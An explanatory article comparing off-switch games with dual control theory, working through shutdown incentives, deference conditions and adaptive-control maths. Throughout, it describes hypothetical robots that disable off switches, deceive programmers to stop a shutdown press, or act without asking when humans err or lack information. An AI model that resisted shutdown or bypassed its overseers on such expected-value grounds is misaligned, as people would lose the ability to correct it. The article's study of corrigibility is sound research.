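# Deference under reward uncertainty: off-switch games compared with dual control

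## What problem does each theory try to solve?

Off-switch games and dual control are mathematical theories of how a machine should act when it lacks a fact that matters to its task. In an off-switch game, the machine is a robot that works for a human and does not know how good its planned action would be for her. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, or it can defer by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off. In dual control, the machine is a controller that steers an apparatus called the plant, such as a furnace or a ship's rudder. The controller must bring the plant to a target without knowing exactly how the plant responds, and it learns this by sending inputs and observing the results.

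Dual control came out of Soviet automation research in 1960. The off-switch game emerged more than half a century later from a debate over whether people could always switch off an advanced AI.

### Shutdown under a fixed objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Alan Turing's 1951 remark about keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Its authors worry that a capable machine might not let anyone turn it off.

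The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-protection will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract it. His stock example, from a March 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly, and the robot will act to prevent it. A robot can have a reason to resist shutdown without a programmed survival instinct, though some people have replied that no machine would resist without one. Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If disabling the switch takes time and effort that lower the score by 0.02, its expected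 score is 0.98, so it disables the switch even though the score gives no credit for survival.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this worry into a formal problem. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they study the shutdown button as the simplest case. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions, which assign each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. $U_N$ is their first attempt at stating their real goals and may be wrong, while $U_S$ rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into a single function $U$ that makes the agent shut down when the programmers press the button and otherwise pursue $U_N$. $U$ must also give the agent no incentive to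 prevent or cause a press, and must lead it to build only subsystems that also obey the button.

The obvious way to combine $U_N$ and $U_S$, counting $U_N$ if nobody presses the shutdown button and $U_S$ if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up some utility to stop the programmers from pressing the button, for example by deceiving them. If the reward is too high, the agent will give up some utility to get the button pressed, which could mean deliberately doing harm until the programmers try to shut it down.

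So the two branches have to balance. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had started from a more lurid scene, an AI watched by a person with a finger on a detonator, and looked for a way to make the AI indifferent so that it would have no motive to seize the detonator. Soares and his co-authors built a version of this for their own model by adding a correction to the shutdown branch. For a first action $a_1$ the correction is

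$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. Both branches are now worth $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1]$, and the agent will pay nothing, however little, to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when the press comes.

Such an agent chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the button. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it will not accept any inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. It also misvalues some gambles. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent built a small arm that pressed its own button on tails, "no press" would happen only with heads. The formula therefore values the arm at 10, and the agent builds it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the result as a robot that is, at best,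 indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot does not fight for control of the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

Their alternative was to supply a reason by making the robot unsure what the human wants and letting it treat her use of the switch as evidence. Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the utility function and doubted that it would help. In an example they admit is overly simple, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what that involves. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. It is uncertain only about which drug works better, and its rule for deciding what counts as good is as fixed as the chess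 robot's.

### Feldbaum's question

Alexander Aronovich Feldbaum (1913–1969) had degrees in power engineering and mathematics. According to *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, a biography from his institute in Moscow, he stated optimal control as a mathematical problem in 1948 and presented the general version to a group of mathematicians under Lev Pontryagin in the early 1950s. Their work led to the maximum principle, a central result of optimal control theory. Feldbaum also ran a laboratory that built optimizers, devices that search automatically for a plant's best operating point. An optimizer has to try different settings on the running plant to learn which is best.

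Classical optimal control starts from a known plant. Feldbaum asked what the best control law would be when the controller must learn about the plant while steering it. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960), the first of four parts published in *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*, compared the basic problems of communication with those of automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control, and set the design problem of finding the statistically optimal closed-loop system. In a closed loop, the controller sees the plant's response and can react to it. It therefore helps produce the data from which it later learns, whereas a radio receiver estimates a signal it cannot influence.

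In *Dual control theory. II* (1960), Feldbaum derived the optimal algorithm in general form, first for open-loop systems and then for closed-loop ones. *Theory of dual control* (1961) applied it to two cases. In one, the controller keeps a linear plant steady, and in the other, it searches for the lowest output of a plant whose response curve is a parabola. *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended the algorithm to plants with memory. Feldbaum gave his most compact description of the idea in *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), where he wrote that dual control combines "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive ones that bring the plant to the required state.

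Many controllers learn without being dual in this sense. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) distinguishes adaptive control, which considers only past observations, from dual control, which also considers future ones. An adaptive controller may keep improving its estimate of the plant without ever choosing an input in order to improve that estimate.

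### Beliefs and decision processes

The two theories share most of their mathematics, and a small example illustrates much of it. A tidying robot finds a pile of papers on a desk. Throwing the pile out is worth 4 to the owner if it is rubbish and −6 if it is her notes. Leaving it alone is worth 0 in either case. Only the owner knows which it is. Whether the pile is rubbish or notes is the reward parameter, a quantity hidden from the robot that determines how good each outcome is for the human.

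The robot's belief is its probability distribution over what it does not know. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the pile being rubbish. The expected utility of throwing the pile out is the average utility over both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities: $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 6 = 1$. This is greater than 0, so a robot that maximises expected utility and has no further information throws the pile out.

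Suppose the robot now glances at the top sheet, which has handwriting on it in 80% of piles of notes and 10% of piles of rubbish. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the robot sees handwriting, rubbish gets $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and notes get $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The new probability of rubbish is $0.07/0.31$, or about 0.23, so the robot should leave the pile where it is.

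Most real tasks need a sequence of decisions, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. For example, if a room has a thermometer and a heater of known strength, earlier temperatures don't improve a forecast based on the current temperature and power setting.

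Uncertainty about rewards changes what an agent does in this model only if the agent can learn more about the reward. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent in a Markov decision process can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average and behave exactly as before. The tidying robot that is 70% sure the papers are rubbish acts just like one that is certain the job is worth 1. If the robot could look at the papers or hear from the owner, the average would no longer be enough to determine what it should do.

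In a partially observable Markov decision process, some of the state is hidden and the agent gets observations that depend on it. Take the heater again, with unknown strength. Klenske and Hennig write the simplest such system as

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \xi_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the distance from the target at step $k$, $u_k$ is the control input, $\xi_k$ is random noise and $b$ is the unknown strength of the response. The trick is to count $b$ as part of the state. The enlarged state is the pair $(x_k, b)$, and the controller sees only its first component. Klenske and Hennig trace this move to Feldbaum. It treats ignorance about a constant of the plant in the same way as ignorance about the plant's present condition.

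An agent that cannot see the whole state would seem to need its entire history of actions and observations. It does not, because the belief is a sufficient statistic: it retains everything in the history that is relevant to predicting what comes next. Imagine that one tidying robot sees a handwritten sheet and then a printed one, while another sees a printed sheet first. If the sheets are independent samples from the same sort of pile, both robots end with the same belief, and neither could choose better by remembering the order. The problem therefore becomes an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. Write $B$ for the current belief, $r(B,u)$ for the expected immediate reward of action $u$, and $B'$ for the belief after the next observation. The best achievable value satisfies

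$$V_k(B) = \max_u \left\{ r(B,u) + E[V_{k+1}(B') \mid B, u] \right\}.$$

The second term accounts for learning, since an action can be worth taking for the belief it leads to. The equation is hard to solve, and Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, calls the optimal dual control problem computationally intractable.

### The value of free information

For an ideal decision-maker, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Philosophers usually credit this theorem to I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that others had reached it earlier. Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note, Hosiasson printed a closely related argument in 1931, Leonard Savage proved the result in 1954, and Good acknowledged the 1961 treatment by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

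Let $s$ range over the possible states of the world, $a$ over the available acts and $e$ over the possible results of the observation. Let $U(a,s)$ be the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, and define $g(e,a) = \sum_s \Pr(s)\Pr(e \mid s)\,U(a,s)$. Acting now is worth $\max_a \sum_e g(e,a)$. Observing first, and then choosing the best act for whatever turns up, is worth $\sum_e \max_a g(e,a)$. The proof takes two lines:

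1. For any fixed act $a'$ and every result $e$, $\max_a g(e,a) \ge g(e,a')$, and so $\sum_e \max_a g(e,a) \ge \sum_e g(e,a')$.
2. This holds for every $a'$, including the best one, and so $\sum_e \max_a g(e,a) \ge \max_a \sum_e g(e,a)$.

The two sides are equal only when the same act is best whatever the observation shows. They differ for the tidying robot, which throws the pile out only if it sees no handwriting. This policy has an expected payoff of $0.63 \times 4 - 0.06 \times 6 = 2.16$, compared with 1 for acting at once. The difference, 1.16, is the value of information.

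Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof's assumptions. The observation must not disturb the thing observed. His counterexample is an Abbott and Costello routine in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. The decision-maker must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act; someone who expects to be brainwashed by the experiment has good reason to skip it. The proof holds in Savage's version of decision theory but fails in the rival theory that rates an act by what the act would be evidence for. Every expectation in the proof also uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, so an observer who is mistaken about what the evidence means will expect to gain from looking and may lose.

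Both theories rest on this inequality. In the basic off-switch game, the human's decision is the observation and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it, so the theorem applies almost unchanged. In dual control, the input that would reveal most about the plant may also push it away from the target, so the controller usually has to weigh the value of the information against the loss in performance.

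If the tidying robot's initial confidence that the pile is rubbish is 0.99 instead of 0.7, handwriting on the top sheet would lower it only to about 0.93. Throwing the pile out is the better choice at any confidence above 0.6, so no possible result of the glance changes the decision. The glance is therefore worth exactly zero, although the robot is still not certain. In an off-switch game, the robot has the same kind of motive for consulting its owner, because her answer might change what it does. That raises the question of whether the robot would still defer once it was no longer uncertain.

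## Why does an uncertain robot leave its off switch alone?

A robot designed to satisfy its owner's preferences, but uncertain what they are, benefits from letting her switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this idea as a game short enough to solve by hand, which they wrote up in 2016 and published in 2017. Much of the later work keeps their game and changes one or two of its assumptions.

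### The moves and the payoffs

The robot is considering one action, such as throwing out the pile of papers on its owner's desk, and it moves first. It can act at once, defer to the human or switch itself off.

If the action goes ahead, it is worth $U$ to the human, whether or not the robot asked her. If the robot ends up off, the outcome is worth 0. The human knows $U$, the game's reward parameter. The robot has only a belief about $U$, but it receives the same payoff as the human. The off-switch game is therefore a small assistance game, a cooperative game in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. The same four researchers had introduced such games earlier in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

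The model is a heavy simplification, with one human, one robot, one decision, and no penalty for asking or for disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract game that represents many more complicated situations. They suggest that, at the extreme, the two players could be the human race and all AI systems together.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when it is worth $U$ to her. Deferring is then worth $E[\pi(U)U]$ on average. Without her, the robot would do the better of acting, worth $E[U]$, and switching itself off, worth 0. The deference incentive is the difference:

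$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}.$$

The robot defers if $\Delta$ is positive. If $\Delta$ is negative, it acts at once when $E[U]$ is above 0 and switches itself off when $E[U]$ is below 0.

### A rational human

A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when $U \ge 0$, so deferring to her is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Theorem 1 has two parts. With a rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. The proof is short:

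1. Whatever $U$ is, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0. The same must hold on average, so $E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max\{E[U],0\}$ and $\Delta \ge 0$.
2. Deferring beats acting at once by $E[\max(U,0) - U] = E[\max(-U,0)]$, the expected harm that her veto prevents. This is positive if $U$ might be negative. Deferring beats switching off by $E[\max(U,0)]$, the expected benefit of the actions she allows, which is positive if $U$ might be positive. $\Delta$ is the smaller of these two margins, so it is positive when both are.

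The tidying robot is again 70% sure that the pile is rubbish, with 4 to gain if it is right and 6 to lose if it is wrong. If it asks the owner, the expected payoff is $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$, compared with 1 for acting at once, so $\Delta = 1.8$. This equals the expected loss she would prevent, $0.3 \times 6$. The glance at the top sheet was worth only 1.16 because handwriting, unlike her answer, is an imperfect clue. At 99% confidence the glance was worth nothing, but asking her is still worth $0.01 \times 6 = 0.06$.

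Only uncertainty about the sign of $U$ matters here. A robot that knew the job was worth between 3 and 50 to its owner would be very unsure of her preferences but would gain nothing by asking.

For a continuous case, suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 2$. Acting at once is worth 1. Writing $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ for its density, deferring to a rational human is worth

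$$E[\max(U,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) = 0.691 + 0.704 \approx 1.396,$$

so $\Delta \approx 0.396$. The robot expects her to stop the action about 31% of the time, and in those cases she averts an average loss of 1.28.

If the mean were 3 instead of 1, $\Delta$ would fall to about 0.06, because she would rarely have anything to correct. If the mean were −1, the robot left to itself would switch off, but $\Delta$ would still be 0.396, because she would let the good actions go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted $\Delta$ for many normal beliefs and found that it grows with the robot's uncertainty, shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, and goes to zero as the uncertainty does.

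At that limit the robot is certain of $U$. The averages drop out of the formula, leaving $\Delta = \pi(U)U - \max(U,0)$, or

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -(1-\pi(U))\,U & \text{if } U \ge 0, \\ \pi(U)\,U & \text{if } U < 0. \end{cases}$$

Neither line can be positive, and for any $U$ other than zero, $\Delta$ is zero only if the human always chooses correctly. This is Corollary 1 of the paper, which says that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of $U$ if and only if the human is rational. Suppose the robot knows that the pile is rubbish and that its owner wrongly vetoes 5% of such jobs. Then $\Delta = -0.05 \times 4 = -0.2$. The labels on the two cases appear to be swapped in the printed formula, which would otherwise make $\Delta$ non-negative however bad the human's judgement, contradicting the corollary.

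So a robot that is certain about the reward has an incentive to disable its off switch only if the human can make mistakes. If the human is perfect, the robot is indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose a random device operates the switch and lets the action proceed with probability $p$, regardless of $U$. Deferring to the device is worth $pE[U]$, which lies between 0 and $E[U]$ and so cannot beat the better of the two. With the normal belief above and a fair coin deciding the outcome, deferring is worth 0.5 and $\Delta = -0.5$. The robot would disable a switch that lightning might trip but leave alone one that only its owner can press, even though the switches may be identical, because only her presses carry information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the random case to the indifference that Soares and his co-authors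 had arrived at, since deferring to a random device can at best tie with the better alternative.

Real people fall between the perfect judge and the coin. To model them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action proceed with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

$\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. As $\beta$ approaches 0, she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit, her choice becomes a coin toss. She errs mostly when little is at stake. With $\beta = 1$, she allows an action worth −0.5 about 38% of the time, but an action worth −5 less than 1% of the time.

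Theorem 2 gives the deference incentive for any normal belief:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human corrects the robot by overriding what it would have done without her. A correction is a veto if $\mu$ is positive and permission to go ahead if $\mu$ is negative. The product $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ would be the average loss from her corrections if they were independent of $U$. The other term is the gain from their dependence on $U$. It equals the variance of the belief times the average slope of $\pi$, which measures how much more readily she allows an action as it gets better for her. If the average slope is zero or negative, $\Delta$ cannot be positive. The slope is also close to zero for someone who gives nearly the same answer to everything, from whose answers the robot learns little.

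The derivation uses a standard identity for normal variables, $E[U\pi(U)] = \mu E[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)]$. Subtracting $\mu$ from both sides if $\mu$ is positive, or 0 if it is negative, gives the theorem. For the rational human in the example, the gain is 0.704 and the cost is 0.309, and the difference matches the earlier 0.396 up to rounding.

For the noisily rational human there is an even simpler test, which Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved on the way to another result: $\Delta \ge 0$ exactly when $|\mu| \le \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. They take $\mu$ to be positive and rewrite $\Delta$ as a negative multiple of an integral, in which a function symmetric about zero except for its sign is averaged over a normal distribution with mean $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. When that mean is zero, the two halves cancel. A symmetry argument covers negative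 $\mu$. With mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the robot defers to anyone whose $\beta$ is below 2:

| Human | Chance she allows an action worth −2 | Value of deferring | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0% | 1.396 | 0.396 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 12% | 1.210 | 0.210 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 27% | 1.000 | 0 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 38% | 0.792 | −0.208 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.500 | −0.500 |

A robot can be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt about what it should do, so $\sigma$ is small. Even if something were wrong with the driving, the toddler could hardly tell what it was, so $\beta$ is large. Both push $\Delta$ below zero. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because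 it depends on the toddler's lack of judgement. But $\beta$ is the robot's own estimate, so a robot that badly underestimated an adult's judgement would treat her the same way.

Normal beliefs and this particular pattern of errors are convenient assumptions that may well be false. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both. With only two options on the table, any mistake amounts to picking the worse one, so the robot needs just five numbers. They are the probability $p_+$ that the action is good, its average value $e_+$ if it is good and $e_-$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the human chooses correctly in each case. With $p_- = 1 - p_+$, deferring is worth

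$$p_+\,r_+\,e_+ + p_-\,(1 - r_-)\,e_-.$$

(Their theorem is printed with $r_-$ in place of $1 - r_-$, but the proof has it right.) Acting at once is worth $p_+e_+ + p_-e_-$. It follows that acting beats deferring when

$$p_+(1-r_+)\,e_+ > p_-\,r_-\,|e_-|,$$

that is, when the good she would block by mistake outweighs the harm she would rightly prevent.

Whether the robot defers depends partly on which way its owner errs. Suppose the tidying robot's owner is a hoarder, who always saves her notes but also refuses to part with 70% of her rubbish. Deferring to her is worth $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 4 = 0.84$, less than the 1 from acting at once. The robot therefore throws the pile out without asking, even though she would always stop it from destroying her notes.

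Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her, so that ordinary game theory applies. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it odd to model a fallible person as someone who minimises her own utility. They also object that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. In their version, she first sends the robot a set of comparisons, for example between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and chooses at random when two recipes are nearly as good as each other. The robot fits a statistical model of her taste to these comparisons, then decides whether to defer. They recover the earlier result that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. Their criticism does not affect the five-number formula, which depends only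 on her error rates, whatever causes the errors.

### When the robot doubts the answer

Even a human who never errs might fail to convey their preferences to the robot. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the guarantee in Theorem 1 depends on three strong assumptions: that the robot maximises expected utility, that it is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that it has perfect access to the human's preferences.

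The last of these is the easiest to put numbers on. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors, in which a robot called Rob may book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always accurate, asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$. Now suppose there is a probability $\epsilon$ that the answer misleads. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, or deceiving herself. Wängberg's formula then makes deferring worth

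$$0.9(1-\epsilon)(45) - 0.1\,\epsilon\,(5) = 40.5 - 41\epsilon,$$

which falls below 40 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Neth points out, a similar example exists in which the robot is confident enough to skip the question.

The example's result depends largely on the assumption that Alice is equally likely to make an error however much is at stake. If her mistakes instead followed the noisily rational rule with $\beta = 1$, she would almost never reject a hotel worth 45 to her, and deferring would still beat booking by about 0.48. A constant error rate is the better model when the errors come from something like a noisy microphone, which garbles important and unimportant answers alike. The noisily rational rule is better when the person is merely undecided, because she will still get the important answers right.

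Neth also separates deferring from learning. The value-of-information theorem implies that Rob should always be willing to hear Alice's answer before deciding, since the information is free. But deferring means carrying out the answer, so Rob can no longer hear "no" and book anyway. At an error rate of 2%, a rejection leaves Rob about 84% sure that Alice dislikes the hotel. Booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, because she would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gain 45 on average if she likes it. Rob would therefore book despite the rejection if allowed to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their reasoning exactly analogous to the value-of-information theorem, but the analogy holds only while Alice's answer is reliable enough that Rob would follow it voluntarily.

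Neth considers the reply that Rob is behaving sensibly, because if Alice very probably wants the hotel, a stray "no" is weak evidence against it. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it so hard to write down the right reward function, and the right prior over reward functions is presumably no easier to write down. In another of Russell's examples, where the stakes are higher, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange as a side effect. If the robot is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks their answer might mislead it, it goes ahead without asking.

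Neth's other two objections are harder to measure. Some theories of rational choice, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Such an agent may turn down free information because it might be misleading, and designers might want an AI to have this caution for other reasons. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction. A robot that gives some probability to updating wrongly will do best, in some decisions, to refuse free information. Neth does not estimate how common these decisions are, but argues that nobody has given good reasons to think them rare, and that a single irreversible action could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

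### When the robot knows something she does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that a robot might understand her preferences perfectly and still need an off switch, because she might know a fact about the world that it doesn't. A capable robot is at least as likely to know something she doesn't, since it may have more sensors and read faster. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation, and found that the best joint strategy can then have the robot bypass a perfectly rational human.

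Their File Deletion Game shows how. A user wants some files deleted, and her AI assistant has code for the job. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only she knows. The code is of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for 2.0, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
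|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is a crashed computer. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always defers, the user learns nothing from being asked. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she says no and gets 0. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she says yes. The two versions are equally likely, so the policy is worth 1 on average.

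Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The user knows this policy, so she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. She says no on version 1.0, avoiding the crash, and yes on version 2.0. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, and modern code is worth 0 and 5, for an average of 7/4. No pair of policies can do better. Yet running legacy code on version 2.0 is slightly harmful, and the user would have stopped the assistant if she had known which code it was running.

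The assistant bypasses her here because asking is the only way it can tell her anything. If it could name the type of code, it could always defer, she would say yes only when the code and system match, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant always defers in some optimal pair of policies if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human's own observations already cover everything relevant in the assistant's. The original off-switch game is a special case.

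Between these extremes, partial remedies can backfire. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and running it is worth:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to defer, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, always deferring is worth 7/6, but running type A code without asking and deferring only on type B is worth 4/3. Here, giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the assistant defers less when it observes less, or when it gains a richer but still limited way to send messages. Even if the user ignores what a question implies, a better-informed user or a less-informed assistant can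 still mean less deference.

The policies in these examples maximise the human's own payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown to get a higher payoff could still be a mistake, because the payoff function in a model may not capture everything people care about.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for asking, and the outcome is worse. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will topple. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. To her the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, an average of 49, so she would approve it if asked. She would step in only if she thought a hazard more than about 34% likely. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects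 her to say yes, so it goes ahead without asking and the load topples. The robot in this game can only go ahead or ask, whereas the one in the original game could also switch itself off. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would take the request as a warning and stop the grab.

Adding a second robot can also make a robot stop deferring. Agrawal and colleagues describe two AI agents that each control one advertising campaign. Either agent would defer to the marketing manager if the other agent were off. But each is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's, so each launches its own without asking, in case the manager decides to run only the other campaign.

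In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. They acknowledge this as a further limitation, because a robot with another source might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

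## How does dual control weigh acting against learning?

A controller has to produce its own evidence, unlike the robot in the basic off-switch game. For example, it learns how strongly a heater works by turning the heater on. An input has a dual effect if it changes both the system being controlled and how uncertain the controller will be later. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) take this idea from Feldbaum and describe a controller whose inputs have a dual effect as able to learn actively.

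Some control problems have no dual effect. If the controller knows every coefficient of a linear plant and is unsure only of its present state, it can subtract the effect of its own input from each measurement, so a large input reveals no more than a small one. If the noise is also Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the best policy is certainty equivalence, which means acting as though the current best estimate were correct. Certainty equivalence is no longer optimal in general when the controller doesn't know how strongly the plant responds to its input.

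### Certainty equivalence and caution

Consider the plant

$$y(t+1) = y(t) + b\,u(t) + e(t),$$

where $y$ is the distance from the target, $u$ is the input and $e$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The gain $b$ is how far one unit of input moves the output. The controller measures $y$ exactly but does not know $b$, and may not even know its sign. Its belief about $b$ is a normal distribution with mean $\hat b$ and variance $P$. After it applies $u$ and sees the result, Bayes' rule gives

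$$\hat b' = \hat b + \frac{Pu}{1+Pu^2}\,\bigl(y(t+1) - y(t) - \hat b u\bigr), \qquad P' = \frac{P}{1+Pu^2}.$$

The bracketed term is the forecast error, the gap between the output and what the controller expected. It changes the estimate but not the new variance, which depends only on the old variance and the size of the input. An input of zero leaves the variance $P$ unchanged.

A certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimate $\hat b$ as the true value of $b$ and chooses the input that would then bring the output to zero, $u = -y/\hat b$. With $y = 1$ and $\hat b = 0.5$, the input is −2, no matter how unreliable the estimate is.

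The average squared output after an input $u$ is

$$E[y(t+1)^2] = (y + \hat b u)^2 + P u^2 + 1.$$

Certainty equivalence makes the first term zero and ignores the second, which is the penalty for pushing through a gain the controller does not know. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives the cautious input

$$u = -\frac{\hat b\, y}{\hat b^2 + P}.$$

With the same $y$ and $\hat b$, the cautious input is −1 when $P = 0.25$ and −0.4 when $P = 1$. At $P = 1$, there is a 31% chance that $b$ is negative, in which case the input pushes $y$ in the wrong direction. The expected cost at this $P$ is 5 for the certainty-equivalent input, 2 for no input and 1.8 for the cautious input.

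As $P$ shrinks to zero, the two rules come to give the same input. Ritschel (2025) points out in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture course at the Technical University of Denmark, that this input can still be wrong for the true plant, because an adaptive controller's estimate can be wrong even when its calculated uncertainty is very small.

### Planning more than one step ahead

The cautious input is the best one for a controller with a single step left. A controller with more steps to go must also consider the belief it will have when it makes its later choices. The present output and the belief together make up the hyperstate, here the three numbers $(y, \hat b, P)$, and the Bellman equation runs over all of them:

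$$V_t(y,\hat b,P) = \min_u E\bigl[\,y(t+1)^2 + V_{t+1}\bigl(y(t+1),\hat b(t+1),P(t+1)\bigr)\bigr].$$

$V_t$ is the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onward. This is the belief equation from the first section, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise.

One solves it backwards. On the last step the cautious input is optimal, and substituting it gives

$$V(y,\hat b,P) = 1 + y^2\,\frac{P}{\hat b^2+P}.$$

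The fraction is the share of the squared error that remains, on average, because the controller does not know $b$. It is 80% in the example with $P = 1$, 50% with $P = 0.25$, and 0% if the controller knows $b$ exactly. Learning is valuable because it lowers this fraction before the last step.

One step earlier, the controller has to average $y'^2 P'/(\hat b'^2 + P')$ over everything it might observe. The same random outcome affects both $y'$ in the numerator and $\hat b'$ in the denominator, and the average has no closed form. The exact solution therefore already fails at two steps, even for a plant with one unknown parameter. Klenske and Hennig add that the polynomials in such ratios grow in degree as the horizon lengthens.

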